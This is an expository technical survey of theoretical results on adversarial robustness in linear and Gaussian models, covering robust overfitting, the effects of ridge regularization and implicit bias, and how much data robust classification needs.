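$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big(y_i - \langle\theta, x_i\rangle\big)^2 + \lambda\|\theta\|_2^2.$$

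As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, the solution approaches the minimum-norm interpolator, the shortest weight vector that fits every example exactly. Gradient descent started at zero reaches the same vector without any penalty.

The training data determine only the part of $\theta^\star$ that lies in the $n$-dimensional span of the training inputs. The minimum-norm interpolator is this part, the projection of $\theta^\star$ onto the span. On average, it has $n/d = 1/\gamma$ of the squared length of $\theta^\star$. With $\gamma = 2$, its component along $\theta^\star$ is only half as long as $\theta^\star$, and it also has a component of length $1/2$ perpendicular to $\theta^\star$. The perpendicular component makes the prediction respond to input changes that don't affect the true answer.

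Donhauser and colleagues measure robustness against consistent perturbations, which leave the true answer unchanged. For a linear rule, they require $\langle\theta^\star, \delta\rangle = 0$. A reviewer objected that this condition suits linear rules and that real attacks may not be consistent. In reply, *Response to Reviewer kE4t (1)* gives the general definition $f^\star(x + \delta) = f^\star(x)$ for any true function $f^\star$, and argues that adversarial perturbations of images were originally meant to be imperceptible, and therefore consistent. In classification, the orthogonality condition is stricter than necessary, because an input far from the boundary can move some way along $\theta^\star$ and keep its label.

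### Two errors with different prices

Let $e_\parallel$ be the amount by which the weights fall short along $\theta^\star$, and let $e_\perp$ be the length of their component perpendicular to $\theta^\star$. Without an attack, the prediction error on a new input is normal with variance $e_\parallel^2 + e_\perp^2$, which is the standard risk (the expected squared error).

An attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$ can shift the prediction by $\varepsilon e_\perp$ in either direction, and chooses the direction that makes the existing error larger. The worst squared error is therefore

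$$\big(|\langle x, \theta^\star - \theta\rangle| + \varepsilon e_\perp\big)^2.$$

The mean absolute value of a normal variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation, so averaging over inputs gives the robust risk:

$$R_\varepsilon = e_\parallel^2 + e_\perp^2 + 2\varepsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\; e_\perp\sqrt{e_\parallel^2 + e_\perp^2} + \varepsilon^2 e_\perp^2.$$

The two errors count equally in the standard risk. Both attack terms contain $e_\perp$ as a factor, so the attack does not increase the risk of a model with no orthogonal component, however large $e_\parallel$ is.

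Suppose $\gamma = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.4$. Multiplying the interpolator by 0.75, a simple stand-in for ridge regularization, moves the weights further from $\theta^\star$ along the true direction but cuts the orthogonal component by a quarter.

| Weights | $e_\parallel$ | $e_\perp$ | Standard risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolator | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Interpolator × 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

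The shrunken model no longer fits the training data. Its predictions on clean inputs are slightly worse, but it is more robust.

Actual ridge regression shrinks some directions more than others. Donhauser and colleagues used random matrix theory to find its risk as $n$ and $d$ grow with $d/n \to \gamma$. For noiseless data, their theorem amounts to two limits:

$$e_\parallel \to a(\lambda) = \frac{\sqrt{(1-\gamma+\lambda)^2 + 4\gamma\lambda} - (1-\gamma+\lambda)}{2\gamma}, \qquad e_\parallel^2 + e_\perp^2 \to a(\lambda) - \lambda a'(\lambda).$$

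Substituting these into the robust risk with $\varepsilon = 0.4$ gives:

| $\gamma$ | Interpolator, standard risk | Interpolator, robust risk | Best ridge, robust risk | Best $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.340 | 0.339 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.766 | 0.746 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.019 | 0.955 | 3.6 |

Ridge improves robustness modestly. At $\gamma = 2$, the benefit is about half as large as the stand-in suggests. At $\gamma = 4$, the interpolator is less robust than a model that always predicts zero, which has a risk of 1. More data lowers $\gamma$, which reduces both the robust risk and the benefit of regularization. This agrees with the observation that more data reduces robust overfitting in deep networks.

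Donhauser and colleagues show the benefit by plotting these formulas, and simulations with $n = 1{,}000$ match the curves closely. For $\gamma > 1$ and noiseless data, an expansion near $\lambda = 0$ also proves that some ridge regularization helps at every positive radius. The standard risk rises only in proportion to $\lambda^2$, because the interpolator already has the lowest standard risk of any ridge solution. The orthogonal error falls in proportion to $\lambda$, so for small enough $\lambda$ the attack terms fall by more than the standard risk rises.

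Nearly the same argument applies to gradient descent over time. When the weights start at zero, each of their components in the span of the training inputs moves steadily towards its final value, so the standard risk never rises. Near the end of training, the remaining improvement in standard risk is second order, but the orthogonal component is still growing at first order, so the robust risk must rise towards its final value. In this model, robustness on new data first improves and then declines while standard risk keeps falling, much as in the CIFAR-10 runs of Rice and colleagues.

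### How the regression model relates to adversarial training

The regression model is not adversarially trained. It learns from clean data, and the attack comes only when Donhauser and colleagues evaluate it. They had two reasons for this choice. Training on consistent perturbations would reveal the direction of $\theta^\star$, because only a weight vector with no orthogonal component can then reach zero loss. Training on unrestricted perturbations minimizes the average of

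$$\big(|y_i - \langle\theta, x_i\rangle| + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_2\big)^2,$$

which cannot reach zero. They conclude that it prevents interpolation and acts much like a ridge penalty.

That conclusion is too strong at small radii. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves that below a threshold radius, the minimizer of this adversarial loss is the minimum-norm interpolator, which fits the clean training data perfectly even though the adversarial loss stays above zero. For the Gaussian model with $\gamma = 2$ and 1,000 examples, the threshold is typically about 0.3. Adversarial training at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ would therefore produce the interpolator, and some shrinkage would still make it more robust to consistent perturbations. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$, adversarial training gives a different solution, so the numbers above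 do not describe it.

### The classifier that adversarial training approaches

Classification can match practice more closely, because a linear classifier can have the correct sign on every perturbed training input. Donhauser and colleagues keep the normal inputs and use the label $y = \mathrm{sign}(x^{(1)})$. The true vector is therefore $\theta^\star = (1, 0, \dots, 0)$, and only the first of the $d$ coordinates matters. The attack uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

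A consistent attack cannot touch the first coordinate. It can shift every other coordinate by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight, which lowers each example's margin by $\varepsilon\|\theta_\perp\|_1$, where $\theta_\perp$ is $\theta$ without its first coordinate. Adversarially trained logistic regression with a ridge penalty therefore minimizes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log\!\big(1 + e^{-y_i\langle\theta, x_i\rangle + \varepsilon\|\theta_\perp\|_1}\big) + \lambda\|\theta\|_2^2.$$

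If some direction classifies all perturbed training inputs correctly, the loss without a penalty has no finite minimum, since lengthening the weights always lowers it further. As $\lambda \to 0$, the direction of the weights approaches the robust maximum-margin solution:

$$\min_\theta \|\theta\|_2 \quad\text{such that}\quad y_i\langle\theta, x_i\rangle - \varepsilon\|\theta_\perp\|_1 \ge 1 \text{ for all } i.$$

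Among weight vectors of length 1, this solution has the largest margin on the worst training example after the attack. Gradient descent without a penalty approaches the same direction.

For any weight vector, let $u$ be the cosine of its angle to $\theta^\star$, and let $t = \varepsilon\|\theta_\perp\|_1/\|\theta\|_2$ be the attack's effect relative to the vector's length. The clean error is $\arccos(u)/\pi$. An attack also defeats every correct prediction whose normalized margin is at most $t$. With $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ the normal density and distribution function, the robust error can be written as

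$$\frac{\arccos(u)}{\pi} + 2\int_0^t \varphi(s)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{us}{\sqrt{1-u^2}}\right)ds.$$

Two classifiers with the same clean error can therefore differ greatly in robustness. Suppose both have weight vectors of length 1, with 0.9 on the first coordinate, which gives a clean error of 14%. If the first classifier puts the rest of its length into one irrelevant coordinate, $\|\theta_\perp\|_1 = 0.44$ and its robust error at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is 16%. If the second spreads the same length evenly over 100 irrelevant coordinates, $\|\theta_\perp\|_1 = 4.4$ and its robust error is 37%.

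### What the classification theorem proves

The theorem gives the limits of $u$ and $t$ for both the ridge solution and the robust maximum-margin solution as $n$ and $d$ grow together. Its proof uses the Convex Gaussian Minimax Theorem, which replaces an optimization problem containing a random $n \times d$ matrix with a simpler one that has the same limiting solution but contains only two random vectors. Averaging then reduces this problem to a few scalar unknowns, including the weight on the true coordinate, the length of the remaining weights, and their $\ell_1$ norm divided by $\sqrt d$.

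The radius in the theorem shrinks as $\varepsilon = \varepsilon_0/\sqrt d$. Donhauser told a reviewer that the robust margin would vanish without this scaling, and that the scaling gives predictions close to the simulations. A dense weight vector of length 1 has an $\ell_1$ norm of order $\sqrt d$, so the effect of a fixed-radius attack would grow with $d$ until it exceeded the margin.

The theorem establishes the limiting formulas, but not that the maximum-margin solution is less robust. To compare the solutions, Donhauser and colleagues had to solve the scalar problem numerically. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\gamma$ between about 3 and 8, the solution with $\lambda = 1$ had lower robust error than the maximum-margin solution, and simulations followed the predicted curves. The solver became unstable at small $\gamma$. The ranking is therefore a numerical finding for particular radii and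 penalties, whereas in the regression model it follows from the formula.

### Smallest margin against average margin

The formulas also do not explain why the maximum-margin solution is worse. Donhauser and colleagues conjecture that it spreads its weights over more coordinates.

A strong penalty keeps the weights small, so all margins are close to zero and the logistic loss is nearly linear in each of them. Minimizing the loss then amounts to maximizing the average margin. With a weak penalty, the weights are large, and the examples with the smallest margins produce almost all of the loss.

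Suppose one direction gives three training examples margins of 1.5, 1.5 and $-0.1$, and another gives each of them 0.5. With weights of length 0.1, the first direction has the lower average loss, 0.647 against 0.668. With weights of length 10, the second has the lower average loss, 0.007 against 0.438.

With 1,000 training examples, the true direction has an average margin of about 0.80, but its smallest margin is typically about 0.001 because some input almost always falls very close to the boundary. A method that maximizes the smallest margin must therefore move away from the true direction.

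Dense weights do this with the least $\ell_2$ length. Let $d = 8{,}000$. Any two training inputs are then nearly at right angles, so adding a small multiple of $y_ix_i$ to the weights raises the margin of example $i$ and hardly affects the others. Raising one margin by 0.5 adds only about 0.006 in $\ell_2$ length but about 0.4 in $\ell_1$ norm, spread over all 8,000 coordinates. Doing this for ten examples raises the $\ell_1$ norm by about 1.3. An attack with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ then lowers every example's margin by about 0.13 more, while the ten corrections raise the average margin by only 0.005. The corrections therefore reduce the average margin under attack, though they can raise the smallest one.

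Simulations support this explanation. Donhauser and colleagues trained classifiers with $n = 1{,}000$, $d/n = 8$ and consistent perturbations of radius 0.1, and rescaled the weights to length 1. As $\lambda$ fell, the smallest robust margin rose and the average robust margin fell. Their $\ell_1$ norm also rose and correlated strongly with robust error. However, the explanation remains a conjecture because nobody has derived the link between $\lambda$ and density from the theorem.

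The same problem is worse under standard training. In 8,000 dimensions, an ordinary maximum-margin classifier can give all 1,000 examples a margin of about 2.8. But a fully dense weight vector of length 1 has an $\ell_1$ norm of about 71, so an attack with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ lowers each margin by about 7.1. In the simulations, standard training with $d > n$ left robust error at its maximum. Adversarial training is therefore a large improvement in this model, even when it overfits. But Clarysse, Hoerrmann and Yang proved in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* that, for other attacks, adversarial training can lower robust accuracy in noiseless linear classification when examples are few and the perturbations are perceptible.

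### Other ways to avoid the maximum-margin solution

If the maximum-margin solution harms robustness, anything that keeps training from reaching it should help. Donhauser and colleagues ran unpenalized gradient descent for 500,000 steps with $d/n = 8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Stopping early gave much lower robust error than training to the end, so robust error also rises during training in the linear model.

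Early stopping and ridge also lowered clean error, whereas deep networks mostly keep their clean accuracy during robust overfitting. The regression model matches deep networks better in this respect, but it was fit without adversarial training at the radius used.

The runs with gradient descent used unrestricted perturbations, which can introduce hidden label noise. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, they can push about 8% of the training inputs across the true boundary while the labels stay the same. To rule this out as the main cause, Donhauser and colleagues repeated the ridge comparison with consistent perturbations. The robust errors were similar for both kinds, and the maximum-margin solution was still worse than the best ridge solution. Hidden label noise therefore cannot be the main cause of this gap at this radius.

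The two kinds of training gave different results at larger radii, where unrestricted perturbations produced more robust classifiers. In experiments with $d = 500$, these perturbations made the training data impossible to fit once $\varepsilon$ was large enough, which kept the training loss above zero and acted as regularization.

Wrong labels can have the same effect. Donhauser and colleagues flipped between 0% and 50% of the training labels, with $n = 1{,}000$ and $d = 8{,}000$, and averaged the results over five data sets. Without a ridge penalty, a moderate share of flipped labels lowered robust error on new data. Enough wrong labels make it impossible to classify every perturbed example correctly, so the training loss cannot approach zero and the weights do not approach the maximum-margin solution. This is good evidence that the perfect fit itself does harm here, since we would otherwise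 expect the extra noise to make the classifier worse. Donhauser and colleagues do not recommend adding noise, because the best ridge penalty gave lower robust error at every noise level.

### Is interpolation to blame, or the choice of interpolator?

In both models, the true vector $\theta^\star$ fits the noiseless training data perfectly and is completely robust to consistent perturbations. The linear model therefore loses robustness because gradient descent selects the perfect fit with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm, not because it fits the data perfectly.

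In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) tested this by changing the optimizer. They proved that, for separable data and infinitesimal steps, steepest descent in a given norm approaches the solution with the largest robust margin relative to that norm. Gradient descent is the $\ell_2$ case, and coordinate descent is the $\ell_1$ case. Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step, so it favours sparse solutions.

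They compared gradient descent with coordinate descent on synthetic data that a linear classifier could fit robustly. When both the true weights and the inputs were dense, the methods had similar generalization gaps without an attack. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the gap was over 20 points larger for gradient descent when training data were scarce. Gradient descent did about as well as coordinate descent after they rewrote each weight as a difference of two squares, which biases it toward solutions with a small $\ell_1$ norm instead of a small $\ell_2$ norm.

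Sparse solutions are not always better. The generalization bounds of Tsilivis and colleagues favour $\ell_2$ when the true weights are dense and the inputs sparse, even under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. In some of their simulations, coordinate descent has no advantage. The classification result of Donhauser and colleagues assumes that the true weights are as sparse as possible, which favours the regularized solution. Their regression result doesn't need this assumption, because normal inputs with independent coordinates have the same distribution in every direction.

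Maximizing the smallest margin may also do some harm even under a better norm. For clean error with noisy labels, *Tight bounds for maximum $\ell_1$-margin classifiers* (2022) finds that classifiers which maximize the average margin under an $\ell_1$ limit learn sparse rules faster than the maximum-$\ell_1$-margin classifier.

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, object that the earlier results cover only specific interpolators and linear models. They prove that every interpolator loses robustness in the worst case over a broad class of smooth functions. But in their bound this loss comes from label noise and disappears without it, so their theorem does not extend the noiseless result.

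### From linear models to networks

The classification mechanism depends on the type of attack. An $\ell_2$ attack penalizes the length of the weights instead of their density, so adversarial training leaves their direction almost unchanged. In simulations at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, Donhauser and colleagues found almost no benefit from ridge regularization. Deep networks still overfit under $\ell_2$ attacks, so dense weights cannot be the only cause of overfitting.

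Independent coordinates also describe photographs poorly, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. Donhauser and colleagues say that their regression theorem extends to correlated inputs, but they do not work out how correlation changes the size of the effect. The ratio $\gamma$ does not carry over directly either, because CIFAR-10 has far more training images than input dimensions, so noiseless linear regression would recover the true weights exactly. The comparison with deep networks depends on treating their many parameters or learned features as the relevant dimension.

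Donhauser and colleagues looked for the effect in neural networks by training classifiers with one hidden layer to tell the digit 1 from the digit 3 in MNIST. They first trained three networks of different widths on the full training data and discarded every image that any of them needed more than 100 epochs to fit. This should remove most mislabelled and ambiguous digits. They then trained networks with up to 10,000 hidden units on 2,000 of the remaining images.

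Even on the cleaned data, robust test accuracy was up to roughly 5 points higher at the best epoch than at the end of training. This only weakly supports the claim that robust overfitting does not need label noise, because choosing the best epoch by test accuracy produces some gain even from random fluctuations. The paper describes attacks only on the test images, so these networks also seem to have had standard training.

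Tsilivis and colleagues used adversarial training in their network experiments. They trained networks with one hidden layer to distinguish 2 from 7 in MNIST at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, using either gradient descent or sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount. Both reached 100% robust accuracy on the training data. Robust test accuracy was on average 4.11 points higher with sign descent over three runs, and it did not decline late in training as it did with gradient descent. In convolutional networks, gradient descent generalized better. So in small networks too, robustness seems to depend on which perfect fit the optimizer finds, but the linear theory does not predict which optimizer will find the more robust one.

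## How much data does robust classification of Gaussian classes need?

In the noiseless linear models of Donhauser and colleagues, robustness improved as the number of examples per dimension rose. In a model with two overlapping Gaussian classes, at a suitable noise level, one example is enough to classify most clean inputs correctly, but the number needed for robust classification grows roughly as $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the input dimension.

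### Two classes and an average

Schmidt and colleagues introduced the model in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. The label $y$ is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input is

$$x = y\mu + \sigma g,$$

where $g$ has $d$ independent standard normal coordinates. The classes are therefore two round clouds centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The vector $\mu$ has length about $\sqrt d$, so a typical coordinate has size about 1. The learner does not know $\mu$.

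The averaging classifier estimates $\mu$ by $w = \frac1n\sum_i y_ix_i$ and predicts the sign of $\langle w, x\rangle$. Multiplying each example by its label gives the negative examples the same distribution as the positive ones, so $w$ is $\mu$ plus noise of standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt n$ in each coordinate.

An $\ell_\infty$ attack lowers the margin $y\langle w, x\rangle$ by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. On new data the margin is normal with mean $\langle w,\mu\rangle$ and standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|_2$, so any linear classifier has robust error

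$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\langle w,\mu\rangle - \varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the normal distribution function. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the clean error.

The noise in $w$ has random signs, so it mostly cancels in $\langle w,\mu\rangle$ but adds up in $\|w\|_1$, which sums absolute values. A noisy estimate can therefore classify clean inputs well and still give the attacker thousands of useless coordinates to exploit.

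### The conditions

Schmidt and colleagues prove three results. The first two hold with high probability for any $\mu$ of length $\sqrt d$.

- If $\sigma \le d^{1/4}/11$, averaging a single example gives a clean error of at most 1%.
- If $\sigma \le d^{1/4}/32$ and $\varepsilon$ is between $\frac14 d^{-1/4}$ and $\frac14$, averaging $n \ge 64\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples gives a robust error of at most 1%. Below that range of $\varepsilon$, one example is enough.
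- If the coordinates of $\mu$ are themselves random draws from a standard normal distribution, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least $\frac12(1 - 1/d)$ when $n \le \varepsilon^2\sigma^2/(8\log d)$.

When $\sigma$ is a fixed multiple of $d^{1/4}$, the last threshold is of order $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$. The upper and lower bounds then grow at the same rate, up to the logarithmic factor.

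The constants are too loose for these results to be very informative at the size of real images. For $d = 3{,}072$, the second result allows $\sigma$ up to 0.23, and at $\varepsilon = \frac14$ its guarantee requires 222 examples. With so little noise, one example gives a good enough estimate of $\mu$ for almost perfect robustness. The third result rules out nothing at this noise level, because its threshold is far below one example.

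### A numerical case

More noise makes the effect visible. Let $d = 10{,}000$, $\sigma = 8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.6$, and draw the coordinates of $\mu$ from a standard normal distribution. Then $\langle w, \mu\rangle \approx d$, and each coordinate of $w$ has variance $1 + \sigma^2/n$, so the robust error of the averaging classifier is about

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt d}{\sigma}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/n}} - \varepsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\right]\right).$$

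| Examples | Clean error (%) | Robust error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | over 99.9 |
| 10 | under 0.001 | 92 |
| 20 | under 0.001 | 45 |
| 50 | under 0.001 | 1.1 |
| 100 | under 0.001 | 0.01 |

The robust error passes 50% at about 19 examples, where the bracket is zero. With sixteen times as many dimensions and twice the noise, one example would still give a clean error of about 6%, but the robust error would pass 50% at about 76 examples, which is four times as many and matches the $\sqrt d$ growth.

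The model also has a large robust generalization gap. Each training example contributes its own noise to $w$, which raises that example's margin by about $\sigma^2d/n$. With ten examples, the average margin is about 74,000 on the training data and 10,000 on new data, and the attack reduces the margin by about 13,000. The classifier is therefore robust on practically all of its training data but on only 8% of new data.

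### Why no algorithm avoids the cost

The lower bound comes from asking what a learner can know about $\mu$ after seeing the data. Given $n$ examples and the normal prior, the best estimate of $\mu$ is the average shrunk towards zero:

$$m = \frac{n}{\sigma^2+n}\,w.$$

As far as the learner can tell, a new positive example is normally distributed around $m$ and a new negative one around $-m$, with the same spread. Suppose no coordinate of $m$ is larger than $\varepsilon$ in absolute value. The attacker can then subtract $m$ from every positive input and add it to every negative one. This gives both classes the same distribution, centred at zero, so no classifier, linear or deep, can do better than guessing.

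Over random draws of $\mu$ and the data, the coordinates of $m$ are normal with standard deviation $\sqrt{n/(\sigma^2+n)}$. The expected robust error is therefore at least half the probability that all $d$ coordinates are within $\varepsilon$ of zero. The logarithm arises because the largest of $d$ standard normal values is typically near $\sqrt{2\log d}$.

In the numerical case with one example, the coordinates of $m$ have a standard deviation of 0.12, and even the largest of the 10,000 is usually below 0.6. The bound on robust error is 49%. But someone who knew $\mu$ could build a linear classifier with almost no robust error, so the obstacle is a lack of data.

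With two examples, the bound falls to 0.2%, because a few coordinates of $m$ now exceed 0.6 and the attacker can no longer erase all of them. But the best possible robust error is still about 49%, because those few coordinates carry so little information.

### Discarding weak coordinates

The exact optimum comes from a result that Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, restate from earlier work. For known centres, round clouds and an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the best robust classifier is linear. Its weights are the coordinates of $\mu$ moved towards zero by $\varepsilon$, and any coordinate smaller than $\varepsilon$ gets weight zero. Call this vector $\mu_\varepsilon$. The lowest possible robust error is $\Phi(-r/2)$, where

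$$r = \frac{2\|\mu_\varepsilon\|_2}{\sigma}$$

is the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio.

Two problems can be equally easy on clean data but have very different values of $r$. Let $\sigma = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 6/\sqrt d$. If $\mu$ has a single non-zero coordinate of size 6, the attack hardly matters in high dimensions. If $\mu$ has the same length but is spread evenly over all $d$ coordinates, each has size $6/\sqrt d$, and the attacker can reduce them all to zero.

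Averaging does not account for this distinction. As $n$ grows, $w$ approaches $\mu$, which gives the best clean classifier but usually not the best robust one. Dan and colleagues simulated a case with $d = 50$, $\sigma = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, in which one coordinate of $\mu$ is 1.1 and the other 49 are 0.1. By the formula above, averaging with unlimited data has a robust error of 19.9%, while a classifier that uses only the 1.1 coordinate has a robust error of 15.9%.

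The difference is larger when data are scarce. In the numerical case with 20 examples, moving the coordinates of $m$ towards zero by $\varepsilon$ lowers robust error from 45% to about 3.5%. With ten examples, the same shift lowers robust error from 92% to about 21%.

Dan and colleagues also found how quickly robust error approaches its minimum. Their estimator applies the same shrinkage to the estimated mean and covariance, and its excess over the best possible error is at most of order

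$$r\,e^{-r^2/8}\,\frac dn.$$

No estimator can improve on $e^{-(1/8+o(1))r^2}\,d/n$ for every problem with the same $r$. The proof uses one fixed perturbation that shifts the class centres from $\pm\mu$ to the closer pair $\pm\mu_\varepsilon$. A robust classifier has to handle that shift, so robust classification is at least as hard as clean classification with centres $\pm\mu_\varepsilon$.

The excess error of clean classification has the same rate, but with the signal-to-noise ratio measured without an attack, which is larger. When $\|\mu\|_2 = 6$ and $\sigma = \varepsilon = 1$, an $\ell_2$ attack lowers the ratio from 12 to 10. This increases the excess error by a factor of about $e^{5.5}$, or 245, for the same number of examples.

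The rate $d/n$ is consistent with the $\sqrt d$ result. The estimator of Dan and colleagues inverts a sample covariance matrix, which requires more than $d$ examples, whereas robustness in the model of Schmidt and colleagues becomes possible with far fewer. But the result of Dan and colleagues assumes nothing about the noise level or the shape of the Gaussian classes, and it covers any norm.

### When more data hurts clean performance

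Averaging takes no account of the attack. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models*, analysed adversarial training on the same kind of data. They use the linear loss $-y\langle w,x\rangle$ and keep every weight between $-1$ and $1$. If $u$ is the average of $y_ix_i$, adversarial training maximizes

$$\sum_{j=1}^d \big(u_jw_j - \varepsilon|w_j|\big).$$

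Each coordinate's weight can be chosen separately. If $|u_j| > \varepsilon$, the best weight is $1$ or $-1$, matching the sign of $u_j$. If $|u_j| < \varepsilon$, the penalty for any non-zero weight exceeds its benefit, so the best weight is zero. Standard training instead gives every coordinate a weight of $1$ or $-1$.

In the simplest case, every coordinate of $\mu$ equals $\mu_0 > 0$. The average weight that adversarial training gives a coordinate is then

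$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt n(\mu_0-\varepsilon)}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt n(\mu_0+\varepsilon)}{\sigma}\right),$$

and the clean test loss per coordinate is $-\mu_0$ times this number. A higher average weight therefore means better clean performance. For $\mu_0 = 1$ and $\sigma = 2$, the average weights are:

| Examples | Standard training | $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | $\varepsilon = 0.9$ | $\varepsilon = 1.5$ |
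|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.01 |

Chen and colleagues study the difference in clean test loss between the adversarially trained model and the standard one, which is not the robust generalization gap. When $\varepsilon < \mu_0$, this difference first widens with more data and later shrinks to zero. It is sure to widen as long as

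$$n < \max\Big\{\tfrac32,\; 2\log\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon/\mu_0}\Big\}\Big(\frac{\sigma}{\mu_0}\Big)^2,$$

which is about 18 examples for $\varepsilon = 0.9$ in the table. When $\varepsilon > \mu_0$, the difference widens forever. More data makes the learner surer that each coordinate is too weak to survive the attack, so it discards them all.

The proof by Chen and colleagues mistakenly gives weak coordinates, those with $|u_j| < \varepsilon$, a full weight of the wrong sign instead of zero. With $u_j = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.8$, a full weight contributes $-1.3$ to the objective if its sign is wrong and $-0.3$ if its sign is right, while a zero weight contributes $0$. Correcting the mistake halves the difference between the models but does not change the regimes.

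The mistake matters more in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020), where Min, Chen and Karbasi use the same formula to track the clean test loss of the adversarially trained model by itself. They report that more data helps at small radii and eventually hurts at large ones, while at radii just below $\mu_0$ it helps, then hurts, then helps again. With the correct weights, the regime just below $\mu_0$ disappears under the linear loss. More data always helps when $\varepsilon \le \mu_0$, and for larger radii it helps briefly and then hurts.

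In one of their simulations, which does not rely on the faulty formula, more data does hurt at first and then help. They classified one-dimensional Gaussian data with $\mu_0 = \sigma = 1$ using a threshold chosen to make the fewest errors under attack. As the amount of data increased, clean error rose and then fell for $\varepsilon$ between 0.7 and 1.0, but kept rising for larger $\varepsilon$. In another simulation, with two-dimensional support vector machines, more data raised the clean test loss at $\varepsilon = 0.7$ even though the signal in each coordinate was 1. The boundary between the regimes therefore depends on the loss and the model.

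Min and colleagues also constructed a problem in which more training data raises clean error. Inputs lie at $N$ positions along a line, with positive examples at height $0.1$ and negative ones at height $-0.1$. The classifier chooses a boundary height around each position. The default height is zero, which classifies both classes correctly. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, an attacker can push a positive training example down to $-0.15$. The classifier lowers its boundary there to fit the pushed example, and so misclassifies the clean negative input at the same position. Each newly sampled position causes errors on one class, so clean error climbs from zero towards 50%.

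In all these cases the harm is to clean performance. In the linear-loss model, the robust test loss per coordinate is

$$(\varepsilon-\mu_0)\Pr(u_j > \varepsilon) + (\varepsilon+\mu_0)\Pr(u_j < -\varepsilon),$$

and this falls with every added example at any radius. Robust overfitting usually looks like the reverse, since deep networks lose robust accuracy while their clean accuracy mostly survives.

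### From Gaussian classes to images

The number of examples needed depends heavily on the data distribution. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose coordinates are all $1$ or $-1$, each agreeing with its class slightly more often than not. A linear classifier again needs many more examples to be robust. But rounding each coordinate to the nearer of the two values undoes any attack with $\varepsilon < 1$, so a classifier that rounds its inputs first needs only one example. On MNIST, where images are nearly black and white, adding a rounding-like first layer to a network greatly reduced the number of images it needed for robustness. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

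On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. This matches the Gaussian model's prediction that robust classification needs more data, but it does not test the $\sqrt d$ rate. Schmidt and colleagues note that real images may have less noise than the model assumes. A network's architecture can also build in useful assumptions about images, as convolutional layers do, whereas the lower bound assumes no prior knowledge of the direction of $\mu$.

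These theorems describe the effect of the number of examples but do not model the course of training. The averaging classifier is given by a formula, and Chen and colleagues analyse the exact minimizer of the adversarial loss. The Gaussian model can therefore explain why the robust generalization gap is large and why more data narrows it, but not why robust accuracy fell during training in the runs of Rice and colleagues, where the training set stayed the same.

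The regime in which more data keeps hurting is also unlikely to describe photographs. When all coordinates are equally strong, it begins where the attacker can make the two classes identical, so that no robust classifier exists. Measurements by Yang and colleagues show that CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are too far apart for that at the usual radius. The average value of a single pixel may still differ between classes by less than $\varepsilon$, and a linear classifier on raw pixels could then lose many of its coordinates. But a deep network combines pixels into features, and the strength of those features can't be inferred from the distances between images.

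## When is a perfect fit harmless to robustness?

In the Gaussian model, every training label is correct. When some labels are wrong, a model that fits its training data perfectly has to reproduce the mistakes. Overfitting is benign if such a model still does almost as well on new data as any model could. In some theorems, benign overfitting can survive an attack, while in others even a small attack turns it into severe overfitting. These results are compatible because they assume different kinds of input.

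### Wrong labels in high dimensions

Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, proved a favourable result. Their classes are centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with independent noise of roughly unit size in each coordinate, and a small share $\nu$ of the labels is flipped. Gradient descent starts at zero and minimizes the adversarial loss of a linear classifier. The dimension $d$ must be at least of order $n^2$ and of order $n\|\mu\|_2^2$, and $\varepsilon$ must be small enough for a linear classifier to fit the training set robustly. After unlimited training against an $\ell_2$ attack, the robust error is at most

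$$\nu + \exp\!\left(-C_1\left[\frac{\|\mu\|_2^2 - 4\varepsilon\|\mu\|_2}{(C_2+\varepsilon)\sqrt d} - \varepsilon\right]^2\right).$$

If $\|\mu\|_2$ grows faster than $d^{1/4}$, the fraction grows without limit and the bound approaches $\nu$. No classifier can do much better, because nobody can predict which labels will be flipped.

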